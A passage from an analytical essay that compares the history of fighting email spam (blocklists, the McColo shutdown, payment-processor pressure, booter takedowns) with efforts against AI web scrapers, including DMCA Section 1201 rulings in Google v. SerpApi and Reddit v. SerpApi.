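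Some victims of scraping would fare better than Gordon under such a test. LWN and kernel.org can point to slow servers and processors that do nothing but serve bots, but they would have more trouble connecting the damage to a particular defendant. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a provider must prove that the defendant's own emails caused its losses, and worried that such a rule might protect less prolific spammers. A company responsible for a small share of a site's bot traffic could likewise argue that its own requests did not cause the site's losses.

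### e360 and the risk to defenders

In 2006 e360 Insight, a marketing company in Illinois, sued Spamhaus for putting it on the blocklist. Spamhaus objected that a US court had no authority over a British organisation, then withdrew from the case. The judge ruled for e360 by default and awarded it $11,715,000 based on a sworn statement by its owner. The judge also ordered Spamhaus to stop listing the company, an order that the appeals court lifted in 2007, according to a report by Leyden.

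The appeals court also sent the damages back for a proper hearing. e360 raised its claim to $135 million, failed to produce evidence on time, and won $27,002 in 2010. The following year the Seventh Circuit cut this to $3 because e360 had calculated its lost revenue instead of its lost profit. By then e360 had gone out of business. Spamhaus (2011) says a large Chicago law firm defended it without charge. A volunteer blocklist without that help might have given up.

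The company also sued Comcast, a US internet provider, for blocking its email, and lost. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects providers that restrict material they consider objectionable. The judge held that this protection covers mistaken blocks made in good faith, according to Next TV's *Comcast Wins Ruling Against ‘Spammer’*. The law therefore helped to defeat spam by protecting providers that filtered it.

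Anyone who publishes a list of abusive scrapers could face a claim like e360's. Cloudflare can afford to defend itself, but a volunteer who maintains a shared blocklist may not be able to. Section 230 may not help either, because Congress wrote it for companies that block objectionable material, and a site that refuses a scraper is blocking a visitor.

### Did technology beat spam?

Technology beat spam in the inbox. For about two decades, filters have achieved the second kind of "outlasting", in which the attack continues but users hardly notice it. They have also kept improving. According to Google, Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in late 2024 than in the same period a year earlier.

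People who cite spam as proof that arms races never end are right that filtering takes continual work. Spammers now hide behind trusted services, and Kaspersky found them using Google Docs and Google Forms to distribute investment scams. But defenders don't necessarily lose an endless arms race. Email providers can pay for new filters because they spread the cost over billions of accounts and their own customers get most of the benefit.

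Law did less than filtering but made some filtering easier. Graham thought stricter laws might not reduce the amount of spam sent but would help filters catch it, because the unsubscribe notices they require are easy to recognise. Email providers have since imposed their own rules. From February 2024 Gmail required anyone sending 5,000 or more emails a day to meet its conditions, according to Expanded Ramblings' *Gmail Statistics (2026)* (2026). The conditions include authentication and, for marketing email, an easy way to unsubscribe. In November 2025 Gmail began rejecting more of the email that breaks these rules, according to Leave Me Alone, which sells an unsubscribing tool.

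Congress had required an opt-out 20 years earlier, and most spammers ignored it. Gmail has more leverage over legitimate marketers than the FTC did, because marketers need to reach Gmail users under their own names. Cloudflare has similar leverage only over crawlers that identify themselves.

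## Cutting off the suppliers that bot operators depend on

Some of the sharpest falls in spam came from action against companies that many spammers relied on at once, rather than from filtering individual emails, as Gmail does, or prosecuting individual spammers. A spammer who loses a web host or a bank account has to stop and find another. If only a few companies will serve spammers, one company's decision to stop can interrupt dozens of them, including some whom nobody has identified.

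This could also work against scrapers. A company that rents out residential proxies must advertise, answer customers and take payments, so it is much easier to find than the anonymous bot operators who use it. Shutting it down raises C, the cost of getting a page, for all its customers.

### Who supplies spammers and scrapers

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) traced spam from the inbox to the delivery of the goods. In one example from October 2010, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers, sent out an advertisement for Viagra. The spammer's domain name came from a Russian registrar, a server in China directed visitors to the site, and a machine in Brazil displayed the shop. The customer's payment went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from Chennai, India, ten days later. The shop belonged to an affiliate program, a business that handles sales and delivery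 and pays spammers a commission, typically 30% to 50%.

Scraping involves a similar division of labour:

| Job | Spam | Scraping |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding where traffic comes from | Botnets | Residential proxy networks and their resellers |
| Running the software | Hosting companies | Hosting and cloud companies |
| Selling the product | Affiliate programs | Scraping services and sellers of ready-made data |
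| Providing the money | Shoppers who pay by card | AI companies and other business customers |

A small scraping company may buy in most of this, while a large AI company can do nearly all of it itself.

### McColo

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included fake pharmacies, sites with child sexual abuse images and the controllers of six major botnets. Complaints to the company achieved nothing. In November 2008 its two internet providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, saw the results of a *Washington Post* investigation and cut it off. The botnets' hijacked computers still worked, but they could no longer receive instructions on what to send from the machines that controlled them.

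Google (2009) measured a 70% fall in spam after the shutdown. By January the volume had risen 156% from its low point, to about 77% of the old level. According to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), the rise began two weeks after the shutdown, but full recovery took four months. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) suggested that spammers were building sturdier botnets, or holding back volume to avoid exposing another hosting company.

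*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam fell sharply there too, but the spam that disappeared was disproportionately the kind that simple checks already caught. On some days before the shutdown, the provider rejected 900,000 emails addressed to people who didn't exist, compared with about 50,000 a day afterwards. Blocklists also caught a smaller share of the spam that remained. Customers whose provider already filtered well would therefore have noticed less improvement than the overall drop in spam suggests.

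The benefit could be greater for websites, because residential proxies carry the traffic that simple checks miss. But connectivity providers, which disconnected McColo when its customers were doing far worse things, seem unlikely to disconnect a hosting company merely because its customers scrape.

### Three banks

Levchenko and colleagues wanted to know which supplier spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, identified the affiliate programs behind the shops, and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks received the money. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The researchers hadn't bought from every shop, so they assumed that shops in the same program used the same bank. Their orders supported this assumption, with two exceptions.

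Domain registration was also concentrated, with one Russian company accounting for almost 40% of the domains, but a spammer could buy a new domain elsewhere for under a dollar. Web hosting was even easier to replace, because criminals sold access to hijacked computers in Asia for $5 to $10 per thousand.

Sellers needed days or weeks to open a new bank account. The bank, the card network and usually a payment processor all had to agree, and most banks would not knowingly take such risky customers. Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for four more months, during which many programs changed banks, but the new orders revealed only one bank that the study had not already seen. The researchers proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks that served spammers. A few undercover purchases could update the list of these banks faster than sellers could open new accounts,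 giving defenders the advantage that attackers usually have.

### What happened when the payments stopped

Card networks and brand owners soon tried something similar. A company would order a counterfeit version of its own product, find out which bank took the payment, and complain to Visa. Visa could fine a bank that kept the seller as a customer, or ultimately bar the bank from its network.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 affiliate programs through this campaign, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software. They tried to place 676 orders over two years, of which 429 succeeded, and matched the results to about 170 complaints. A seller's account nearly always disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then checked what happened to their next order from the same program:

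| Next order | After a complaint (48 accounts) | Account closed without a complaint (185) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Paid through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further order succeeded | 21% | 18% |

The bottom row shows a much smaller effect than the others. Complaints drove sellers to new banks but made them only slightly more likely to stop taking payments altogether. The method understates closures, because a program that lost five accounts in turn and then closed would appear only once in that row. Changing banks was also expensive. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller that left on bad terms could lose more than $1 million.

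The campaign did far more damage to sellers of counterfeit software than to online pharmacies. In November 2011 one manufacturer began complaining about every counterfeit software program and each new account that a program opened. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, identified the manufacturer as Microsoft and reported that 90% of the programs folded. The complaints may not have caused all of the closures, because a Latvian bank that several programs used collapsed in the same month, but the sellers themselves blamed payment problems. The online pharmacies were richer and faced a less thorough campaign. Most of them survived, although one of their advertisers complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

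Sellers adapted to this pressure as well. Some pharmacies telephoned new customers or demanded a scan of their identity documents to keep out undercover buyers. One advertiser said that only about 10% of orders were going through as a result. Two programs that sold software stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their banks, since nobody else had complained. Pharmacies also began to disguise their sales as cosmetics or groceries. When the study began in 2010, close to 90% of their payments carried the correct category, but in its last two months about 70% carried a false one. But the sellers lost customers by adapting, while the investigators' main expense was a few tens of dollars per order.

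Scraping probably has no supplier as critical as Visa was to spam. Spam depended on millions of Western shoppers who wanted to pay by card and would not go to much trouble to pay another way. An AI company that buys scraped data can pay by bank transfer, and has good reason to help its supplier if one payment method fails.

The market for denial-of-service attacks shows how much the effect of cutting off a supplier depends on the customers. Services called booters flood a website or home connection with traffic for about $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. When PayPal stopped serving booters, vDOS, one of the largest, turned to Bitcoin. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) used vDOS's leaked database to show that customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.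 A related analysis found that only 11% of its PayPal customers did. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until the police arrested its operators.

### Police action against booters

Booters resemble proxy networks more closely than online pharmacies do. They sell traffic by subscription and have to advertise, and some resell the capacity of larger booters. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured how the number of attacks worldwide changed after the authorities acted against booters. Decoy servers recorded one common type of attack over five years, and the researchers checked these records against the booters' own published counts. They then modelled the growth and seasonal pattern of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the level the model predicted.

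| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums, a hacking site, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A UK court sentences a man linked to vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

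Because the researchers found the dips before matching them to events, some of the matches could be coincidences. Other well-publicised sentences also had no detectable effect. Differences between countries make the results more convincing. After the FBI's action, attacks on American targets fell by 49%, while attacks on French ones barely changed. The researchers think France's separate French-language market may have insulated it from the news.

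The longest effect came from closing a marketplace. The owner of Hack Forums banned booter advertising after a phone call with an FBI agent, and customers then had more trouble finding a seller. Seizing sellers' websites gave the remaining sellers more room to gain customers. The December 2018 action closed two of the three biggest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. One of the two closed booters returned under a similar name in March. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% after the Webstresser takedown, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who led it.

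A larger operation was no more effective. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied the seizure of 49 booter domains in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. More than half of the first group returned, typically within a day, and all of the second group returned, typically within two days. Their new addresses drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors, yet the first round reduced attacks by only 20% to 40% for about six weeks, and the second had almost no effect. Two major booters survived both rounds, according to *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

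Britain's National Crime Agency had more success with customers. It bought Google advertisements warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on American ones continued to rise. Vu and colleagues report that the advertisements cost a few thousand pounds, but their effect disappeared soon after they ended. Warnings that deter teenagers may not work on a company that has already taken legal advice.

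### Spending on defence or on arrests

In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Anderson, Barton and colleagues argued that society spends too much on defending itself against online crime and too little on catching offenders. For example, one botnet sent about a third of all spam in 2010 and made roughly $2.7 million for the people who ran it, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. If other spammers earned at the same rate, spammers made about $8 million in total, less than 1% of the amount spent on prevention.

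"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" concludes that governments should spend more on "hunting down cyber-criminals and throwing them in jail". It notes that the number of attackers is easy to exaggerate, since a few gangs are often behind many incidents. An arrest can protect everyone, whereas a company's own defences mainly protect its customers.

Spammers earned so little partly because filters hid most of their advertisements, so the comparison doesn't show that the $1 billion was wasted. Deciding where to spend more depends on whether another million dollars would achieve more in filtering or in policing, which these totals don't show. Arrests also need cooperation from the country where the offender lives, and Anderson and colleagues blamed Russia for providing too little in the case of spam.

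Their reasoning about duplicated effort applies well to scraping, since the administrators of LWN, kernel.org and SourceHut have each had to work out their own defences against the same sort of traffic. The comparison of costs and earnings may not carry over, because scraped text could be worth far more to AI companies than spam was to spammers. An operator with that much to gain will also pay more to replace a supplier that the police shut down.

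### Action against residential proxy networks

In May 2024 the US Justice Department announced the arrest in Singapore of YunHe Wang, whom it accused of running a proxy service called 911 S5. According to the department, free apps that promised private browsing had turned people's computers into proxies without the owners' knowledge, and the network covered more than 19 million IP addresses. Prosecutors said Wang made $99 million by selling access to these addresses. The service had closed in 2022 but returned under another name before the arrest. In May 2025 American and Dutch authorities shut down two more services, Anyproxy and 5socks, which sold access to hacked routers.

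In these cases, prosecutors focused mainly on hijacked devices and the fraud and hacking that the proxies helped hide, rather than on scraping. Nobody appears to have published figures for scraping before and after the cases.

In January 2026, Google used legal action to take down the domains that controlled the devices in IPIDEA's proxy network, and it set Android's built-in protection to remove apps containing IPIDEA's code. Google said this cut the number of devices available to the network by millions. It also said the people behind IPIDEA controlled about a dozen proxy brands that looked independent, so customers who thought they had several suppliers may have had only one.

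The nearest thing to a measurement of the effect on scraping is Corbet's report that attacks on LWN eased for a few months and then returned. It covers one site, and scraper traffic rises and falls for many reasons. Still, the respite lasted about as long as the four months of relief that email users got from McColo's closure, and LWN did not have to do anything to get it. By the three standards for outlasting scrapers, the action against IPIDEA gained time for every site that its customers were scraping.

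It would be hard to make proxies scarce. There are fewer devices than the 250 million addresses that Spur counted, because households' addresses change. Even so, a takedown could remove most of a very large network and still leave more than enough proxies to copy a site like LWN.

The price of proxies matters more. Suppose the hypothetical operator spends half of its 0.02 cents a page on proxies. If a takedown doubled their price, the operator's cost would rise to 0.03 cents a page, still well below the page's value of 0.1 cents. The operator would keep making money until proxies became nine times as expensive. Operators with less valuable targets would give up sooner, and those already paying for CAPTCHA solutions or full browsers could absorb less of an increase.

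Takedowns can also help identify bot operators whom website owners can't identify from their logs. Investigators who seize a proxy company's servers may find out who its customers were, if the company kept records and the customers gave real names. Similarly, after somebody leaked the database of the booter LizardStresser, British police arrested six people who had bought attacks and visited about 50 others who had registered.

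### Suppliers beyond the reach of a takedown

Courts can shut down a network of hijacked devices because hijacking is illegal, whatever the customers do with it. Some proxy companies instead pay people to share their connections, or get permission through an app's terms. Some of their customers have ordinary uses for these services, such as checking how an advertisement or price appears in another country. Closing every hijacked network would help the device owners, but scrapers could move to the lawful services, so websites might see little difference.

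App stores and device makers could impose stricter rules than the law does, much as Visa does for banks. Google and Apple could refuse apps that resell a user's internet connection, or require much clearer consent. These rules wouldn't reach cheap television boxes sold with proxy code preinstalled and without Google's certification. They would also give two more large companies a say over who can use the web, and Google runs its own search crawler and AI business.

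The small number of AI companies that pay for scraped data may be the closest counterpart to the three banks in the spam case. They are easier to find than the proxy networks and have far more to lose, but they can buy the data from a supplier and may not ask how the supplier got it.

Large companies that run crawlers from their own addresses don't need these suppliers. Action against proxy networks would not have reduced the traffic from Amazon's crawler, which PatronView's owner stopped with one blocking rule.

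## Making it illegal to break through a bot check

A bot check that no longer stops bots can still be useful if getting past it is illegal. Most people could force the padlock on a garden shed, and the law against burglary is much of what keeps them out. A CAPTCHA that cheap software can solve adds little to C, the operator's cost per page, but a penalty for solving it could add a lot to pF, the expected penalty.

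The main US law of this kind is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Congress passed it in 1998 to protect encrypted films, software and other digital works from piracy. Ticketmaster used it against bots in 2007, and a news publisher, Google and Reddit have recently tried to use it against scrapers.

### What Section 1201 requires

Section 1201 forbids circumventing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or supplying tools or services for doing so. Section 1201(b) separately covers tools that defeat measures against copying. The New York federal judge Stein (2025) sets out the main definitions in *In re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. A measure "effectively controls access" if, in its ordinary operation, people can reach the work only by supplying information or going through some process or treatment, "with the authority of the copyright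 owner". The phrase about the owner's authority became the main point of dispute in the Google case. Circumventing a measure means descrambling, decrypting, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing or disabling it without that authority.

A lock can "effectively" control access even if it is easy to break. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), film studios sued people who distributed a program that decrypted DVDs. The defendants argued that the encryption was too weak to count. The judge rejected this because the law would then protect only locks that nobody could break, which need no legal protection. A court can reduce the damages for someone who had no reason to know they were breaking the law, but a bot operator who wrote code to imitate human visitors could hardly claim that.

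Victims can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). The hypothetical operator from the earlier examples earns a profit of 0.08 cents a page. If every page took a separate act of circumvention, a 1 in 250,000 chance of paying $200 would, on average, cancel that profit. If each act opened 100 pages, the chance would have to be 1 in 2,500.

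Total damages quickly become absurd for a company that scrapes on a large scale. SerpApi, the scraping company that Google sued, calculated that even the minimum award of $200 per request would come to $7.06 trillion, according to PPC Land's *SerpApi files motion to dismiss Google's DMCA scraping lawsuit*. That total covers about 35 billion requests, or 100 million a day for just under a year. SerpApi cited the figure as evidence that Congress never meant the law to apply to scraping.

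In practice, a defendant can't pay more than it has. A company with $5 million that had sent 35 billion requests would be risking about 0.014 cents per request, a tiny fraction of $200. A court order to stop might force it to close, which could cost it much more.

### Ticket bots

In *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007), Ticketmaster used the copyright in its ticket pages to sue a company whose software helped ticket brokers get past its CAPTCHAs and request tickets automatically. The judge found that the CAPTCHA controlled access to a copyrighted work, because customers couldn't reach the pages without solving it and most automated programs couldn't solve it. This rejected RMG's argument that the CAPTCHA only regulated ticket sales. The judge ordered RMG to stop while the case continued, and in 2008 Ticketmaster won about $18 million by default.

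In *United States v. Lowson* (2010), prosecutors relied on wire fraud and computer-misuse law, not the DMCA. The defendants ran Wiseguy Tickets, which used a network of computers to get past CAPTCHAs, bought about 1.5 million tickets and made more than $25 million in profit. The two owners pleaded guilty, and in 2011 the judge sentenced them to probation and community service.

Congress then passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, which forbids circumventing a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or keep its queue fair. The Act covers public events at venues with a capacity of more than 200, and it applies even if the security measure doesn't protect a copyrighted work. It also covers anyone who resells tickets that they knew, or should have known, someone had bought this way. Only the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce the Act,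 so fans and ticket sellers can't sue under it.

The FTC brought its first cases more than four years after the law passed. Its main actions up to the end of 2025 were:

| Year | Defendants | Penalty or claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Three New York ticket brokers and their owners, who bought more than 150,000 tickets | $31 million in penalties, reduced to $3.7 million because the defendants could not pay |
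| 2025 | Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, over nearly 380,000 tickets | The FTC alleges that it used thousands of accounts and disguised its IP addresses to exceed Ticketmaster's limits |
| 2025 | Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation | The FTC and seven states allege that the companies knowingly let brokers exceed purchase limits and profited from the resales |

The New York brokers paid about $25 a ticket, which a broker could easily make back by reselling a seat at a popular concert. The last case complicates the idea that legal protection can make up for a weak bot check, because the FTC accuses the check's owner of letting people through.

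No reliable count of ticket bots before and after the BOTS Act seems to exist, but bot operators had clearly not given up almost six years after it became law. When Ticketmaster's sale of Taylor Swift tickets broke down in November 2022, the company blamed bots, and a Live Nation executive told a Senate committee that it had faced three times as much bot traffic as ever before. Ticketmaster had an obvious motive to blame bots for its own failure, and its figures included requests that it had blocked.

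The Act's weakness was probably the low chance of punishment, since the penalties were large on paper. Ticket bots should be easier to catch than scrapers, because a broker has to offer the tickets for sale before the event, whereas someone who copies an article may never show it to anyone.

### Why robots.txt is not a lock

Ziff Davis publishes CNET, PCMag, Mashable and more than 40 other titles. It sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and added a claim under Section 1201, alleging that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, had ignored its robots.txt files. Judge Stein dismissed the Section 1201 claim in December 2025. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes this as the first ruling in an AI copyright case on whether ignoring robots.txt violates Section 1201.

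Stein gave two reasons. First, robots.txt does not control access, because a crawler can read the page without supplying any information or going through any process. Second, OpenAI had not circumvented anything. An earlier New York case required the defendant to disable the measure by an act comparable to decrypting a file or hacking into a computer, and OpenAI had only disregarded a request.

Ziff Davis cited *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding*, a 2007 ruling in which a Pennsylvania court treated robots.txt as an access control. That case involved the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. Stein explained that a robots.txt file there prevented users from seeing an archived site, and that the Pennsylvania judge had warned against applying the ruling to robots.txt in general. Robots.txt can therefore count as an access control when a server enforces it, but not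 when visitors are free to ignore it.

Stein also dismissed a claim for unjust enrichment and part of a trademark claim, but the main infringement claims continued. In *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding*, the law professor Goldman reports that Stein refused to let Ziff Davis rewrite the Section 1201 claim. Goldman doubts the publisher ever expected the claim to succeed. He also notes that the ruling depends on the wording of Section 1201, so it doesn't settle whether robots.txt matters under other laws.

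### Google v. SerpApi

SearchGuard, which Google launched in January 2025, does much more than robots.txt. It sends an unfamiliar visitor JavaScript that makes the browser report details about itself. A person's browser does this without the person noticing, while most bulk scrapers fail and get no search results. According to Google's complaint, SearchGuard blocked SerpApi at first, but SerpApi soon learned to pass its requests off as human and to share the pass from one solved challenge with many other machines. SerpApi's founder has described "fake browsers using a multitude of IP addresses", as quoted in Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

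Google estimates that SerpApi sends hundreds of millions of requests a day, which is hard to reconcile with the company's finances. Novaknown lists SerpApi's price as about $9 to $25 per 1,000 searches. At the lower price, 100 million paid searches a day would bring in more than $300 million a year, yet SerpApi reports revenue of a few million dollars. Discounts and repeated attempts might explain some of the gap, or Google's estimate may be too high.

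Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 to defend the choices of websites and copyright holders, according to its general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*. Google also complained about the cost of answering billions of automated requests. The first motive fits Section 1201 much better than the second.

On July 20, 2026, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the whole complaint. Google had described its search results as public information that it collects and arranges by relevance. It often shows these results beside a Knowledge Panel, an information box that may contain a licensed photograph. The judge ruled that where a results page contains nothing copyrighted, SearchGuard does not control access to a copyrighted work. Google cannot refile that part of the case.

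Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, welcomed the ruling and argued that SearchGuard has little to do with copyright. The same was true of Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA, but the important difference is that Ticketmaster owned the copyright in the pages behind it. According to the passages from the order that Masnick quotes, Google did not claim any copyright in its results pages.

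The judge dismissed the claims about licensed photographs because Google had not shown that their owners authorised SearchGuard. Google argued that its licences to display the photographs implied permission, but it gave no facts about the licences' terms. The judge allowed Google to try again on this point.

Google won several other arguments, PPC Land reports. The judge let it sue without owning the copyright, because Section 1203 of the Act gives that right to "any person injured". She accepted that disguising automated requests as human and sharing a solved challenge would count as circumvention. She also ruled that a company can be liable for providing a circumvention service even if it doesn't sell it. SerpApi therefore lost on how it gets the pages, the issue that matters most to other websites.

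Google filed a narrower complaint on August 10. It no longer relied on Google Shopping or Google Maps, and it named four sources of permission for SearchGuard. SerpApi (2026) asked the court to dismiss this version too. PPC Land's *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* (2026) sets out the arguments:

| Source of permission | Google's account | SerpApi's reply |
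|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an unnamed licensing partner | Google must make reasonable efforts to protect the content from unauthorised access | The partner may not own the copyrights, and "unauthorised access" normally means hacking |
| Agreement with an unnamed content provider | Third parties must not be able to download the content | A rule against downloading does not control who may see a page |
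| Licence from Reddit | Reddit asked Google to use technical measures against scrapers | Reddit's users own their posts, and Reddit deliberately makes most of them public |
| Google's Privacy Policy | Google promises to protect licensed content | The policy covers personal information, and the word "license" appears only in "driver's license" |

Google did not show the court any of the three agreements or quote their main terms. It named only two specific works, photographs of the baseball players Babe Ruth and Willie Mays. SerpApi replied that the Ruth photograph, from 1921, is out of copyright and that Google had not shown that the Mays photograph, from 1951, is protected.

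On November 9 the judge rejected all four sources, according to Novaknown. She called the claims about the licensing partner "bare and conclusory", although she accepted that an owner can give permission without a written contract. Novaknown also quotes Meredith Rose of the campaign group Public Knowledge, who thinks Google has "talked themselves into a little bit of a corner". To win, Google has to argue that its results pages are full of other people's copyrighted work, which is uncomfortable because Google collected that work by crawling.

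*Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the judge gave Google until November 30 to file a third version of its complaint. If Google missed that date, the dismissal would become permanent. Schwartz points out that neither dismissal means SerpApi's scraping is lawful, because the judge ruled only on whether Google had alleged enough to continue.

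### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit also sued over this scraping. It blocks unapproved scrapers from its own site, and alleged that they took its users' posts from Google's results instead. Reddit (2025) accused SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy of scraping almost three billion results pages containing Reddit content in two weeks. It also sued Perplexity, whose AI search engine allegedly used the results. Reddit published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and said that Perplexity soon repeated its contents. The canary-token researchers used much the same method.

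On July 31, 2026, eleven days after the first Google ruling, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's Section 1201 claims go ahead. *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains the reasoning.

Google shows only snippets of Reddit posts, and SerpApi argued that these were too short for copyright. Judge Engelmayer replied that the rule against protecting short phrases covers expressions of one to four words, such as names and slogans. He found it plausible that at least some snippets of several sentences were original enough to be protected.

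**Control of access.** SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any human can read. The judge compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house to its residents and stays shut for other visitors. Because SearchGuard treats people and programs differently, the pages are not freely open to everyone.

Reddit's users give it broad rights over their posts, and Reddit's agreement with Google restricts how Google may use those posts and requires protection against unauthorised access. Judge Engelmayer ruled that this could be enough to show that the access controls had the copyright owners' authority. A copyright owner has to allow access controls in general, but doesn't have to approve each one.

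Perplexity argued that buying scraped data does not break the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). Judge Engelmayer found that Reddit had accused it of more than buying data, because Perplexity allegedly chose the search settings and ran the searches itself. The law can therefore apply to some AI companies that pay for scraping. A company that buys a finished dataset without asking how it was collected could still use Perplexity's argument.

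Courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must also connect the circumvention to copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit required a connection in a 2004 case about garage door openers, and the Ninth Circuit refused to require one in 2010. Engelmayer did not choose between the two rules because he thought Reddit's claim satisfied both.

Engelmayer did dismiss the Section 1201(b) claim, because SearchGuard controls who can see a page but doesn't stop a visitor from then copying it. The judge in the Ticketmaster case had said that a CAPTCHA both controlled access and prevented copying. Engelmayer also dismissed state-law claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because they overlapped with copyright, but he allowed a civil conspiracy claim to continue.

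Reddit's case also shows that operators abroad can be hard to reach. US courts presume that a US law does not apply overseas unless Congress clearly said so, but they can still apply it if the relevant conduct happened in the United States, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* explains. Engelmayer found that Reddit had alleged enough activity in the United States to continue its circumvention claim against Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Reddit could not find AWMProxy, and the case is continuing without it.

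### Why the same anti-bot system produced two results

The two cases involve the same scraper, the same anti-bot system and many of the same pages. Both judges let a company sue even though it didn't own all of the copyrights, and both thought that disguising a bot as a person could be circumvention.

Part of the difference comes from what each company tried to protect. Google tried to protect every results page, although the judge concluded from Google's own description that some pages contained nothing copyrighted. Reddit's case concerned only Reddit content, which is largely people's writing and includes tens of thousands of posts and comments that Reddit wrote itself.

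Reddit also gave more detail about its contracts. Pixel Envy's *SerpApi's Motion to Dismiss Reddit Lawsuit Fails*, quoting Ars Technica, notes that Engelmayer said his decision did not contradict the first Google ruling, because Google had merely said that it had licences. That explanation became less convincing in November, when Google relied on its Reddit licence and still lost. However, Google had quoted only Reddit's description of the agreement, so a complaint that quoted the agreement itself might have done better.

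The judges also seem to read the statute differently. A measure must require "information, or a process or a treatment, with the authority of the copyright owner". Those last words could mean that the owner must have authorised the lock, or only that visitors need the owner's permission to get through it. Gonzalez Rogers took the first view, following the Ninth Circuit. Reddit (2026) argued in its brief that owners need not help design, install or run a lock, and that it had authorised SearchGuard anyway. Engelmayer agreed that Reddit had plausibly given permission, and thought it impractical to expect companies to update their licences whenever one of them introduced new security.

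Engelmayer's approach suits the web better, because publishers rarely know which bot filter a search engine or CDN is using. But Gonzalez Rogers's approach prevents a company from using other people's copyrights, without their clear consent, to keep competitors away from public pages. Neither ruling binds other judges, so the result of a new case may depend on where the plaintiff files it.

### What a website would need

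A news publisher that puts its own articles behind a bot check has a simpler case than Google or Reddit, because it owns the work and can authorise the check itself. Other sites are in a weaker position. PatronView's database consists mostly of facts about donors, which copyright does not protect. LWN owns its articles but probably not its readers' comments. Thousands of people wrote the code on kernel.org and licensed it so that anyone could copy it, so a court might doubt that they wanted a bot check in front of it.

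The check must also make visitors do something before they can see the page. A login, a CAPTCHA or a JavaScript test has a reasonable chance of qualifying. A rate limit is less likely to qualify, because a scraper with enough IP addresses can stay under it.

The statute's reference to applying "a process" describes Anubis's proof of work almost exactly, but a bot that completes the computation has arguably done everything Anubis required. SearchGuard and CAPTCHAs are meant to keep machines out, so a machine that passes them has done so by deception. A site using Anubis could strengthen its position by stating that the puzzle is only for human visitors, though none of these rulings tested that.

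Publishers that let search engines copy their pages need those copies protected too, as Reddit found. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* advises companies to document what their partners may do with the data, what security the partners must provide, and the partners' authority to install it. This advice suits Reddit, whose licence to Google is reportedly worth about $60 million a year, but most publishers have no such contract with Google and are in no position to demand one.

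Finally, the site needs a defendant it can identify and that is worth suing. Reddit persuaded Engelmayer that it may have lost licensing income because SerpApi gave Perplexity a way to avoid paying. An AI company facing $200 or more for each act of circumvention might find a licence cheaper, even if its chance of losing in court were small, but an anonymous operator doesn't have that reason to buy one.

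### What Google did outside court

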